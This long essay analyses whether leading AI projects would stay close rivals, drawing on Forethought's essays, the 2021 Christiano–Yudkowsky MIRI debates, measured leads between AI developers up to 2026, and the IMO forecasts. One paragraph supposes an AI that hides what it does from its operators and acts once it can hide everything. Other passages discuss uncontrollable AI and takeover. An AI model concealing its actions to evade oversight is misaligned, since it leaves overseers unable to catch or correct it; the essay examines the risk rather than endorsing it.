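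Dai's argument does not depend on any project having better technology than the others, so it can hold even if progress is gradual. But it assumes AI that reliably does what one person wants, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee. Copies of a single AI would also have to gather information from thousands of places, and they would all make the same mistakes. The argument gives us reason to expect fewer and larger powers, but less reason to expect only one, because a state has ways to stop a foreign company from absorbing its economy.

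Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (August 2025) considers the same possibility for countries. Once AI and robots can do both mental and physical work, a country can use its output to build more of them, which raises output further. Growth may then keep accelerating, though most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much. In the essay's model, output follows the accelerating curve *k*/(*T* − *t*), with the same *k* for every country but an earlier *T* for larger ones, so the largest country ends up with nearly all output.

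In practice countries trade, so what matters is the group of countries that trade with one another. If the United States, which produces a quarter of world output, stopped trading with other countries, the other three quarters could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else.

Under the formula, a country that starts with 60 per cent of world output and stops trading reaches 90 per cent when its output has grown 16-fold and everyone else's has grown 2.7-fold. To reach 99 per cent, its output has to grow almost 200-fold while the rest of the world's triples. A country with a small majority therefore has to grow enormously to become dominant, without anyone else copying it, attacking it or catching up in the meantime.

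Forethought thinks the United States could come to produce more than half of world output. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar increase in the ratio of American output to everyone else's, from 1:3 to 8:3, would give the United States about 70 per cent. However, Britain never came close to producing half of world output, and its gains took well over a century. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half, so the group could in principle outgrow everyone else without any change in its share.

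Cutting off trade would be expensive because no country makes everything it needs. Forethought imagines a sudden stop in trade reducing output everywhere to a third of its previous level, which would still leave the leader with more than half of world output. If the economy were doubling every few weeks, the leader might accept a few weeks or months of lower output in exchange for permanent dominance. It could also cut ties gradually, or threaten to leave unless it got trade terms that preserved its advantage.

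A bloc that outgrew the rest would also set a precedent for its own members to split. If 51 people out of a hundred can join up and leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can then do the same to the remaining 25. Forethought thinks that a shared ideology could prevent this among allies, and that a government could prevent it within one country.

The objection Forethought takes most seriously is that those behind can copy the leader. Countries behind the frontier can adopt what others have already discovered, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. Even OpenAI's announcement of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, made similar systems easier to build, because it included a graph showing that the model performed better when it used more computing power to answer. Developers can also train their models on the output of any AI they can buy access to. This weakens Dai's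 point about selling access, since competitors can learn from the product itself.

Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the leading country. Forethought expects American AI to earn money by directing, for example, German workers in German factories to build better robots. Those robots, and the next generation they helped to build, would then be in Germany. To prevent this, Washington would have to stop its own companies from making very profitable sales. Forethought concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a concerted effort to stop technology from spreading. It thinks this would most likely happen through the United States and its allies extending their existing restrictions on AI chips in order to outgrow authoritarian countries.

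### Copying at whose speed?

In the discussion under the essay, Kokotajlo repeated his objection that copying happens at a human pace. He argued that a new product would be obsolete by the time foreign engineers had taken it apart and worked out how to make it. He also thought leaks would become rarer, because AI systems rather than people would hold the important secrets.

Tom Davidson, who wrote the essay, could not see why copying should speed up less than inventing, since someone who copies starts with more clues. He and Kokotajlo then noticed that they were imagining different scenarios. Davidson had assumed that the Germans would have powerful AI to help them copy, while Kokotajlo had assumed that for some months only the leader would have such AI.

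Davidson and Kokotajlo also considered an intermediate case, in which Germany uses Chinese AI that is six months behind the American. Davidson estimated that during a very fast software intelligence explosion, like the one in the *AI 2027* scenario that Kokotajlo co-wrote, a six-month lead might be equivalent to having about a thousand times as many AI researchers, each thinking four times as fast and much more cleverly. He agreed it was pretty plausible that Germany would copy too slowly to catch up. But he expected software progress to slow down eventually, and thought Germany would then get AI about as good as the American one. If factories and robots still had years of growth ahead of them, Germany would have time to recover. Kokotajlo expected software and industrial growth to overlap, which would leave Germany no such time to recover.

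Who owns the AI matters as much as how good it is. If several American companies compete, Davidson argued, German firms can buy American AI and use it to copy other American products. A single American company would have a strong reason to forbid this. The leader would also need help from companies that are hard to replace quickly, such as ASML, the Dutch maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. ASML could demand a large share of the profits, because it could wait six months and deal with the second project instead. Kokotajlo replied that a superintelligent AI could buy ASML, hack it or hire its suppliers. Davidson thought that working around ASML would take many months, because its factories contain years of its suppliers' output.

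Forethought also considers whether one company could outgrow the rest of the world, and thinks it plausible but unlikely. The company would need a near monopoly on the best AI, which it might keep for a while by buying most of the computing power, lobbying for favourable rules or sabotaging its rivals. In that time it would have to build more machines, buildings and other physical capital than everyone else has.

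The world's productive capital is worth about $400 trillion. Suppose the leading company has $1 trillion of it and nine months before another company catches up. If its machines can double their number every month, it ends with $512 trillion, more than the world's current total. Davidson estimated that just after AGI the doubling time would be about a year, which would give the company only about $1.7 trillion. He later decided that the company would not need monthly doubling until the software explosion had ended, by which time its AI would be far better. He raised his estimate of its chances but still thought he would bet against it. If a rival caught up while the rest of the world had more machines than the company, the rest of the world would learn more from building the next ones, and the company would fall behind for good.

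## Where did MIRI and Christiano disagree in 2021 about rival projects?

In 2019 Christiano told Kokotajlo that a project that hoarded its technology would run short of money, because competitors that sold theirs would have more to invest. In 2021 he defended a similar picture, in which many firms spend heavily on the same goal. Yudkowsky disagreed, as he thought companies and investors were rarely that far-sighted.

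MIRI and Christiano argued in a chatroom, and MIRI published the logs almost unedited as part of the "Late 2021 MIRI Conversations". The main logs run from early September to late November 2021. In the first, Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, discussed how hard it would be to make powerful AI do what people want. Yudkowsky and Christiano then debated the speed of AI progress. Ajeya Cotra, who forecast AI progress for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and Carl Shulman, a researcher who advised it, mostly sided with Christiano, while Rob Bensinger of MIRI mostly sided with Yudkowsky. Rohin Shah of DeepMind, Nate Soares of MIRI and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, also took part.

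Most of the debate was about whether progress would be smooth. By MIRI's summary, Christiano thought people already essentially had the technology for AGI in systems such as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and would scale it up over the coming decades, with its effects growing predictably. Yudkowsky thought nobody yet knew how to build AGI, and that once somebody did, it would probably come as a surprise and soon be able to save or destroy the world. Rival projects came up mainly because one of Christiano's reasons for expecting smooth progress was that so many people would be investing.

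### Almost critical

On 14 September Yudkowsky read "Takeoff speeds" and typed his objections as he went. He accepted that somebody would build a slightly worse AI before an incredibly powerful one, but denied that the slightly worse one would already transform the world. He argued that a precursor with 19 of the 20 necessary ideas has 95 per cent of the technology but may have almost none of the effect (Yudkowsky and Christiano, the log of the conversation).

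One of Yudkowsky's examples was the first nuclear reactor. Each generation of neutrons in a reactor produces the next, and the multiplication factor is the size of one generation divided by the size of the one before. Over 10,000 generations, the number of neutrons falls about 22,000-fold if the factor is 0.999 and grows about 22,000-fold if it is 1.001. Reactors with these two factors are nearly identical, and Yudkowsky wrote that an almost critical reactor existed about an hour before the critical one. He expected self-improving AI to have a similar threshold.

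Christiano had argued in 2018 that evolution had not selected chimpanzees for usefulness, so the leap from chimpanzees to humans is little evidence of what AI developers will find. Yudkowsky returned to this comparison, replying that the leap still shows what is possible. Natural selection added fairly few genes, yet brains selected for chipping handaxes and outwitting other people could also build nuclear power stations. He concluded that some small changes in design must bring a very wide range of abilities, whatever the designer was aiming for. Christiano later said he thought the difference was mostly brain size, which would make it closer to ordinary scaling.

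Yudkowsky's business examples were Bitcoin and Amazon. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with all but one of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions, and no earlier company had 95 per cent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's market value. These examples show that Christiano's second premise is not a general law, although Yudkowsky picked them from among spectacular successes. Bitcoin also fits poorly as a precedent for a single winner, because its code was public and thousands of people copied it. Its sudden success produced both a clear leader and many competitors.

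An AI's behaviour can also change suddenly because of its circumstances, even if its skills improve smoothly. If it could hide only 95 per cent of what it was doing from its operators, it would expect to be caught and so would do nothing alarming, but once it could hide everything, it might act. If Yudkowsky is right about this, rival projects would have no warning either, and having dozens of them would help only if their systems could respond after the AI had acted.

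### An explosion lasting a month

Christiano did not deny that AI might improve itself explosively, which people in the chatroom called going "foom". He expected AI to overtake human researchers when it was about as fast as they were, and asked why this would happen only once AI could double its abilities in ten seconds, rather than when doubling them took a year. He wrote that if the world-ending system could foom in a day, "there was a system years earlier that could foom in a ...", so the earlier system would have been the one to foom.

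Yudkowsky's reactor fits this answer better than it first seems to. Just above the threshold, growth is slow. The number of neutrons takes about 700 generations to double with a factor of 1.001, and about 7,000 with 1.0001. A reactor that passed the threshold gradually enough would therefore start with a slow explosion. A neutron generation lasts a fraction of a second, so even slow doublings are over quickly, while one round of improving an AI has usually taken months of research and training. How closely the two cases compare depends on how short those rounds become.

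A week later Cotra suggested that Christiano and Yudkowsky were closer than they sounded, since Yudkowsky had allowed that the step from subhuman to superhuman AI could take anywhere from two hours to a couple of years. All three agreed that an AI needing two years for an intelligence explosion would come before one needing two hours. Christiano guessed that the time needed would halve each year. At that rate, a month-long explosion would become possible about five years before a day-long one, and a two-year explosion about thirteen years before a two-hour one. Yudkowsky was not convinced that the two-year AI would come even two years before the two-hour one.

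The two-year gap matters because a faster explosion that starts later can overtake a slow one. Suppose the best AI today would need eight years to explode, and each year's system needs half as long as the last. Counting from today, the current system would finish in eight years and next year's in five. The systems built two and three years from now would both finish in four years, and the one built after that in four and a half. The first explosion to finish would therefore take between one and two years. If the time needed halved every month instead, the first would take between one and two months.

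Christiano's answer also matters for rival projects, although he did not apply it to them. Under his guess, a project three months behind would begin its own explosion while the leader's still had more than a year to run. With monthly halving, the leader would finish before the follower began. Even under Christiano's slower guess, the follower would finish three months late, and the gap could grow very large in the last stage.

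Christiano himself described a case of this kind. In the fastest takeoff that seemed plausible to him, AI output doubles once a year for several years. AI then takes over AI research, and the next doublings take six months, then three, and so on. This roughly matches the accelerating growth after the crossover in Bostrom's model. Christiano called the scenario unlikely but coherent. The conversation then moved on to the wider economy.

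In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, Shulman agrees with Christiano that software rarely improves in sudden jumps, and he expects weaker AI to produce a great deal of economic value first. But he thinks broadly human-level AGI would lead to an intelligence explosion or the end of the world in less than a year. On this view, even if progress is smooth, a second project that lagged by a year would be too far behind to compete, so it matters whether the lag would be weeks or months.

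### Secrets

The day after his first comments, Yudkowsky added the objection most relevant to rival projects, drawing on an idea from Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal. Thiel uses "secret" to mean something that people could know but few do, and he argues that innovation has slowed because people no longer believe there are any secrets left to find.

Yudkowsky thought Christiano's essay required a world without secrets of this sort when somebody builds AGI. In that world, nobody could spend $1 billion on the key path to AGI before anyone else had spent $100 million on it. Many powerful actors would know the path and how profitable it was, and would already be investing in every profitable version of it. Yudkowsky wrote that this world "is not Earth" and compared it to an imaginary society from his own fiction, where investors foresee the value of fast vaccines and have factories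 ready before a pandemic begins.

He thought inventors often succeed because nobody else is trying quite the same thing. When DeepMind built AlphaGo, many companies were investing in better software, but no other team of about fifteen people with access to a large company's computers was building a similar system. He wrote that big advances often happen where "investment wasn't dense enough to guarantee overlap".

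Yudkowsky is objecting to a premise about markets, which does not follow from smooth progress. Whether other companies are on the same path depends on what they know, what they can afford and whether they expect to profit. Technology could therefore improve in small steps, as Christiano argues, even if investors miss the important path, as Yudkowsky thinks they may.

When Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky resumed their discussion on 22 September, Cotra tried to state Yudkowsky's objection for him. She suggested that if the AI market were efficient and everyone were pursuing the right research, progress might be smooth, but somebody would also have built AGI much sooner. Yudkowsky said he could imagine writing that if he were arguing on other people's terms, but that he did not naturally think that way.

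Christiano's fullest reply is in the log by Christiano, Ngo and colleagues, which begins the next day. He gave two beliefs, either of which would support his view. The first is that achieving anything generally takes a lot of work, which he called a strong empirical fact about technology. The second is that more people work on a problem when the rewards are larger, which he called "a slightly-less-strong fact about sociology".

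Either belief might be enough to make progress smooth, but only the second gives much reason to expect close rivals, because one large company can do a lot of work by itself. Christiano was also less sure of the second belief, and he seems right to have been, since it is a claim about how people spend money.

Yudkowsky answered that this argument needed more premises. He could agree that inventions often take a lot of work without agreeing that AGI would cost $100 billion, that several parties would each invest $10 billion first, or that the $10 billion would buy large benefits because there are no important thresholds. He also thought that adding core researchers to a team often stops helping once it has about fifty people. If so, a small group with a good idea wouldn't necessarily lose to a rich company.

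Bensinger also argued that even an efficient market can be surprised by a new fact about physics or algorithms, because investors can act only on what somebody has found out. He thought a detailed account of how intelligence works might justify the claim that people already knew the route to AGI, but that the efficiency of the AI industry alone could not.

They also disagreed about whether investors would see profits in time. Yudkowsky expected regulation and slow-moving institutions to keep early AI from earning much. He pointed out that nobody had built new cities with fenced-off roads for driverless cars that worked in 99 per cent of situations. Shulman replied that companies could use AI without much interference in large industries such as software, finance, warehouses and most manufacturing. This affects the number of rivals, because investors have little reason to fund several large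 projects if weaker AI earns nothing.

Yudkowsky took an example from the stock market on 20 September, when share prices were falling because of Evergrande, a Chinese property company whose troubles he had read about several weeks earlier. He asked why anyone should expect investors in AI to react early if traders with so much money at stake had reacted late. Christiano observed the next day that the market was down 1.5 per cent from the previous Friday's close. Yudkowsky agreed that 2 per cent was close to noise and said he had meant the wider swings around Evergrande. The episode is weak evidence for either man's position.

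### Ten years ahead at Go

Yudkowsky usually cited DeepMind as his example of a project far ahead of everyone. When Christiano wrote that an earlier investor could have built a weaker AGI and seized the later project's possessions, Yudkowsky replied that this assumed nobody in the future would have the kind of technical advantage DeepMind had in 2021. He wrote that the pieces of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, may have been scattered around the field, but only DeepMind knew how to combine them.

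Christiano tried to measure the lead in Go. He first estimated that AlphaZero, AlphaGo's stronger successor, was about five years ahead of the nearest competition. He then checked the Elo ratings of Go programs, which had been rising by about 200 points a year. By DeepMind's figures, AlphaZero was about 3,200 points above the best system of 2012, which is sixteen years of progress in about five, or eleven years ahead of the trend. He lowered this to seven to nine years because some of the gain came from more powerful computers and because self-play ratings exaggerate differences at the top, and then settled on about ten. He agreed that this was "just a lot bigger than 5".

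Ten years is longer than any lead in Bostrom's Cold War races. Like Barnett in 2019, Christiano attributed this to DeepMind's unusual spending on Go, where individual programmers had set the earlier records. He told Yudkowsky that applying this to AGI required the further claim that people "won't be working on the problem of acquiring a decisive strategic advantage". He thought nobody could repeat what DeepMind had done with many large organisations working on the problem.

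Yudkowsky and Christiano agreed that they were arguing about whether AGI would be more like an innovation or an industry. Yudkowsky's example of an innovation was the Wright brothers' aeroplane, which flew when earlier machines did not. Christiano replied that so few people had worked on the aeroplane because it had to get much better before it mattered. He expected an invention valuable enough to change the world to have an industry around it.

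Christiano found the atomic bomb a hard case and called it the limit of what seemed plausible for AI. He thought somebody might be able to spend $100 billion for a chance at a decisive strategic advantage. He said it was no coincidence that the country that built the bomb was far ahead in military spending. He first wrote that the United States was practically outspending the rest of the world on weapons, then corrected this to about 35 per cent of global spending on munitions, of which the bomb took a couple of per cent. Shulman made the same point about the richest power. The argument is reassuring about small groups, but it leaves open the possibility that the richest government could gain such an advantage.

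### How much one idea is worth

Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how much a project could gain from a secret idea. On 24 September Christiano said he would be surprised if, within a few years, one clever idea was worth more than spending four times as much on computing. Yudkowsky thought he could easily win a bet against this, and asked about the transformer, the network design behind most modern language models. Christiano looked up the 2017 paper that introduced it and found that the transformer matched earlier translation systems with about a hundredth of the computing power for English to German and about a tenth for English to French. He admitted that this surprised him and counted against his view.

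Christiano still expected such gains to shrink as a field got more crowded. He guessed that a single idea could already give someone less than a tenfold advantage over contemporaries in machine translation, and that the limit would be below twofold for the tasks that transform the world. Earlier that week he had guessed that a year of software progress was worth about as much as doubling the computing power. By that estimate, a tenfold advantage is a lead of a little over three years, and a twofold advantage is a lead of about one year.

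| Case | Gain over contemporaries | Lead, at one doubling a year |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, English to German | about 100-fold | 6.6 years |
| Transformer, English to French | about 10-fold | 3.3 years |
| One idea in machine translation, 2021 | under 10-fold | under 3.3 years |
| One idea in world-transforming AI | under 2-fold | under a year |

The last row comes closest in these exchanges to an argument for expecting rival projects to be near-peers. In 2018, Christiano had not explained why lead times should shrink as the world sped up. If no idea is worth more than a doubling, the lead it gives lasts at most one doubling time, so leads shrink as doublings get faster.

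Christiano's limit on the value of one idea leaves open how many ideas a project can keep private, and for how long. Ten private improvements worth 20 per cent each multiply to about a sixfold advantage, and nobody would notice a jump. A project may also have more computing power than its rivals. The transformer was a large improvement, but it gave its inventors no lasting lead because Google published it and other companies built on it.

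In Christiano's discussion with colleagues, Ngo suggested that the limit might hold partly because innovation is so competitive. Shulman argued that with thousands or millions of people contributing, progress is made of so many small pieces that it averages out. He said it would take a "separate, additional miracle" for AGI to arrive through a huge algorithmic leap just as AI was beginning to speed up AI research. This averaging makes a field's total progress smooth, but it keeps separate projects close only if each of them can use most of the pieces.

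Christiano said he wouldn't be surprised if a project as large as all previous efforts combined totally dominated a field, especially if those efforts were badly coordinated. He would be very surprised if teams of ten or twenty people were still getting hundredfold gains as transformative AI approached. He also said it would count significantly against his view if, the next year, DeepMind was ten times as compute-efficient at translation as Google Brain, Google's other AI laboratory.

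He also mentioned in passing that a new competitor might improve faster than the leaders and overtake them. Whether this looks like a jump depends on when the newcomer first reveals its capabilities. Christiano bet that newcomers would appear when they were slightly worse than the leaders. If one revealed nothing until it was far better, everyone else would be surprised even though its own progress had been smooth.

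### TSMC, Nvidia and the price of competing

Christiano expected spending on AI to grow until it prevented large leads. He estimated that about $10 billion a year was going into AI research and development in 2021, and forecast trillions in spending before the most dramatic changes. By then, a company would be competing with an industry that had already invested that much. Yudkowsky suggested that hundreds of billions might be enough, since it is hard to make a chip with transistors 50 per cent better than those of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced processors. Christiano agreed that at that level "it is hard to pull ahead (though could still happen)".

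The next day Yudkowsky also cited TSMC against Christiano. He argued that even if the path to AGI were as well marked as the path to better chips, one project might still have an advantage over its rivals, as TSMC did and Intel had before it. Chip-making is about the best example of steady progress and enormous investment, and it still had a leader. By 2021 only three companies were competing to make the most advanced processors, largely because the factories cost so much. None of them had used its position to seize power, but a small group with a clear leader is different from the large field of equal competitors that many readers imagined.

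Christiano had also said that Nvidia, which designs the chips most people use to train AI, could charge about ten times what its chips cost because its lead was so large. Yudkowsky asked how Nvidia had kept such a lead when this seemed so unlike the world Christiano described. Christiano answered that Nvidia had historically not sold many chips, so competitors had little to gain by catching up. Now that the market was growing, he expected Nvidia's markup to shrink, its share price to fall behind those of other companies exposed to AI, and buyers to move away from its kind of chip. He admitted he had lost a similar bet over the previous year, when his semiconductor shares rose 50 per cent and Nvidia's rose 70.

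Over the next four years Nvidia's shares rose far more than TSMC's, and Nvidia became the most valuable company in the world, so Christiano would have lost this bet too. Nvidia did have at least one serious competitor in Google, which developed strong chips of its own. But Christiano had argued, as he did about AGI, that large profits attract rivals who soon close the gap, and here the gap lasted for years after the profits had become enormous. One company's record cannot settle the question, but it does show that a company can keep a long lead despite heavy investment in its field.

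High spending also limits how many projects there can be. Christiano thought $100 billion was only a slightly high guess for what Google, or someone else, might spend on training a single model. He expected more firms to share the spending, and thought a sum that large would probably involve big institutional changes and a project outside Google. He estimated that everything needed to build transformative AI, including chip factories and data centres, would cost around $10 trillion, and he thought a lower figure would make a fast takeoff significantly more likely. Christiano also remarked that when using a hundred times more computing means spending $10 billion, people will do it only for the most important tasks.

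Under this forecast, a surprise breakthrough is less likely, but entering the race is also harder. If a model costs $100 billion, only a handful of companies and governments could afford to compete. Christiano seems to have been comfortable with this, and his slow takeoff could happen inside a few very large firms. He told Yudkowsky that Google was already about 1 per cent of the American economy, that in his scenario it and its peers would be more like 10 to 20 per cent, and that wide adoption of AI therefore "doesn't have to mean that many people".

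Yudkowsky agreed that high spending would be evidence for Christiano's view. If investment in a single AGI project passed $50 billion, he would start to see the evidence as slightly favouring Christiano's view over his own. At $10 trillion, he thought it would favour Christiano's view by about twenty to one.

### Dozens of competitors

Yudkowsky allowed that AGI might come from a crowded field rather than one secret project. He thought the first workable path might extend an approach that had already made some people rich, with "dozens of competing chasers for the gold rush". He could also imagine, with a little more difficulty, that the path lay exactly where everyone was already working. Even then, the biggest company might race to the end of it, or somebody might have an advantage like TSMC's. But he was willing to suppose that nobody did, and that progress consisted of many small innovations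 by many actors, each investing perhaps $10 million at a time and all correctly agreeing on where to go next.

"I do think everybody still dies in this case," Yudkowsky wrote. He objected to treating it as the default, because he thought important inventions usually happen in other circumstances, and he wanted to know how Christiano could tell that AI research would change so much. But he expected disaster either way. He had said much the same about the economy. He was willing to grant that early AI might double world output over four years, and asked what difference it made.

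Yudkowsky's reason was that he expected people to fail to control any sufficiently powerful AI, whoever built it. Christiano's earlier investor needs an AI that does what it is told, and Yudkowsky thought Christiano was assuming that everybody at the frontier would find it easy to build one. If nobody can, a balance of power between companies is irrelevant, because the systems are not working for the companies. Whether the systems themselves would compete or combine is a separate question.

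Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed more about how AI would arrive than about whether a smooth arrival would be safe. Christiano was also worried about control, and he too thought the problem had little to do with the number of projects or the speed of takeoff. He told Yudkowsky that the danger of creating new competitors with different goals was "nearly totally orthogonal to takeoff speed", though a fast takeoff would make advance preparation more useful. Asked to imagine how things would look near the end, he thought there was perhaps a 50 per cent chance he would say "oh no this is bad", and he still did not expect a fast takeoff.

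Rival projects did matter to Yudkowsky in one way, because a project with a controllable AI would have to carry out what he called a pivotal act before a less careful project caught up. A pivotal act, which he discussed in the logs with Ngo, is an action that would prevent any later AGI from destroying the world. He told Christiano that if carrying out the act took much longer than six months, or if other people had comparable technology, somebody else would build an AI that exploded. He did not expect governments to gain more time by coordinating, although MIRI's index shows that he, Ngo and Shulman also discussed how the United States and China might do so.

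On Yudkowsky's view, a careful project has only as much time to act as its lead gives it. Dozens of close competitors would leave it very little time, so the prospect of near-peers, which reassured some readers of "Takeoff speeds", did not reassure him.

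## How close have leading AI developers been since 2018?

Yudkowsky's worry makes it important to know how long leads in AI have lasted. The best measurements come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, and start in 2023. Epoch combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI models, into the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150 on this index. Epoch estimates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year after that.

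For earlier years, the main evidence is announcements, which can mislead. OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020. DeepMind trained a larger language model, Gopher, at the end of that year but did not announce it until December 2021. The announcements were a year and a half apart, but DeepMind had a comparable model about seven months after OpenAI's announcement.

### Time at the top

GPT-4 had the highest score on the index for 352 days, from its release on 14 March 2023 until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models took the top place, starting with Claude 3 Opus. They held it for a median of about seven weeks, and OpenAI's o1 held it the longest, for 98 days.

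The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead "has changed hands 17 times" since GPT-4 and concludes that competition has become much fiercer. But Epoch counts changes between models, and a company often replaces its own model at the top. OpenAI's o1-mini took first place in September 2024 and o1 replaced it in December, so OpenAI led for 194 days. It led for another 161 days in 2025 with o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, until Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November. Both of OpenAI's leads were several times longer than seven weeks, though shorter than GPT-4's.

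Some of these leads were also very narrow. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released models that scored 155.85 and 155.55, with an uncertainty of several points in each score. Epoch counts any higher score as a change of leader, and says several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes. It also recalculates old scores as it adds tests, so its list shows who led in hindsight.

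Epoch's scores also allow a rough comparison between companies. The table pairs one strong model from each of five companies with the earlier leading model that had a similar score, and gives the number of days between their releases.

| Company and model | Released | Score | Earlier leader with a similar score | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 161.0 | GPT-5.5 Pro (161.3) | 47 |
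| Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 155.1 | GPT-5.2 Pro (154.7) | 70 |
| Meta, Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | 154.6 | GPT-5.2 Pro (154.7) | 118 |
| Alibaba, Qwen3.7-Max | 19 May 2026 | 153.2 | Gemini 3 Pro (153.4) | 182 |
| Moonshot, Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 151.4 | GPT-5 Pro (150.5) | 195 |

In mid-2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were practically level, Google and Meta were a few months behind, and the strongest Chinese companies were about half a year behind. These figures slightly understate how far behind the followers usually are, because a company's gap is smallest on the day it releases a model. By mid-June, for example, the best score was about six points above Gemini 3.1 Pro's, which is roughly five months of progress at the recent pace.

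American companies built every model that has led the index since 2023. Epoch AI found that Chinese models were an average of 7 months behind over that period, and between 4 and 14 months behind at any given time.

### Models anyone can download

Among models that trail the leaders, Epoch and others have measured open-weight models especially often. These models' parameters, the numbers they learned in training, are public, so anyone can download and run the models. The strongest models have been closed, meaning users can access them only through the developer.

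Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind the best models of any kind between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day, it measured the time since the best model of any kind was last not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. An earlier Epoch study, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found an average gap of three months.

The measured gap depends heavily on the method. Epoch's test counts an open-weight model as having caught up if it comes out ahead in as few as 5 per cent of resampled scores. If it must have the higher score outright, the gap grows to six months. The average gap was 8 points, which is also about six months of progress at 15 points a year. Epoch compares those 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

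Epoch thinks its estimate may be too low for two reasons. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune more heavily for public tests. Closed developers also do not always release their best models.

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compared how well open and closed models can hack. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish without help. One network requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours.

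GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the networks, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before GLM-5.2. AISI therefore put the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks, and warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities.

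AISI also warned that its result does not predict how soon open-weight models will match the closed models of April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen. The same limit applies to every lag in this section. Each lag measures how long ago the leaders were at the follower's current level. Bostrom's argument about a decisive advantage depends on how long the follower will take to reach the leaders' current level, which may be longer or shorter than the lag.

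CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but judged it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. By October Z.ai had a newer model, GLM-5.3. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measured it with a version of Epoch's index for hacking and found it level with the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. So the narrowing of the gap that AISI reported in July had not obviously continued, though the two tests differ too much to show a trend.

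Epoch AI's list of studies, *Open-weight models*, includes a test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs, on which open-weight models were also about seven months behind.

Two estimates from late 2026 seem to disagree. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* compared scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another combined measure. The best public model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65, and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. The article suggested that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind. On 3 December, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put the same Kimi model 93 days behind closed models and Amazon's open-weight Ergo 177 days behind.

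Both could be right. Raschka, who writes about machine learning, measures how long open-weight models took to match a score that closed models had already reached. The November comparison uses the newest closed model, which may score well above that. Artificial Analysis had also just changed its tests, which slightly lowered Chinese models' scores.

Across these studies, the best open-weight model has mostly trailed the best closed model by three to eight months. GPT-4 was an exception. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which uses a test of unusual machine-learning problems, reports that open-weight models took more than a year to match it.

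### The Olympiad forecasts

In November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a question on which their forecasts differed and which would be settled within a few years. They chose whether, by 2025, an AI would reach gold medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students with six problems over two days.

Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) gives an 8 per cent chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold in at least one of the years 2022 to 2025, and a 4 per cent chance that it would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky put the chance of gold at 16 per cent or more. Christiano had raised his estimate after looking up past problems and medal thresholds, because in some years a contestant can win gold by solving only four problems, and some problems that are hard for people are easy for a machine.

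In 2024 Google's AlphaProof, a specialised system for writing formal proofs, solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal. Shortly before the 2025 contest, Epoch AI noted that no AI had yet reached gold and that the best general-purpose language models could solve two of six problems in a similar American contest.

On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced a gold-level score on the International Mathematical Olympiad. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, who said that an experimental language model had worked under the same rules as the students, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet, and had written its proofs in ordinary language. Google DeepMind announced its result two days later. Each company reported solving five of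 the six problems for 35 points out of 42, exactly the gold threshold. The contest's organisers graded Google's answers, while OpenAI had former medallists grade its own.

People argued briefly about whether this settled the forecast. The prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* did not make clear whether the AI had to exist before the 2025 contest or only by the end of the year. Christiano had wanted the stricter reading because that was what he had forecast. The market later paid out for yes, with his agreement.

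Yudkowsky's forecast was therefore better, though he deserves little extra credit for it. He had given the outcome twice the probability that Christiano had, so by strict arithmetic someone who trusted them equally beforehand should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much. Had no AI won gold, that person should have trusted Christiano only about 10 per cent more. One reader thought even the twofold figure was far too high, because neither man had spent much time on the question, and Christiano largely agreed. Christiano had also put only a 4 per cent chance on an AI solving the hardest problem, and neither company's system solved the sixth, which was the hardest by the rule he had set.

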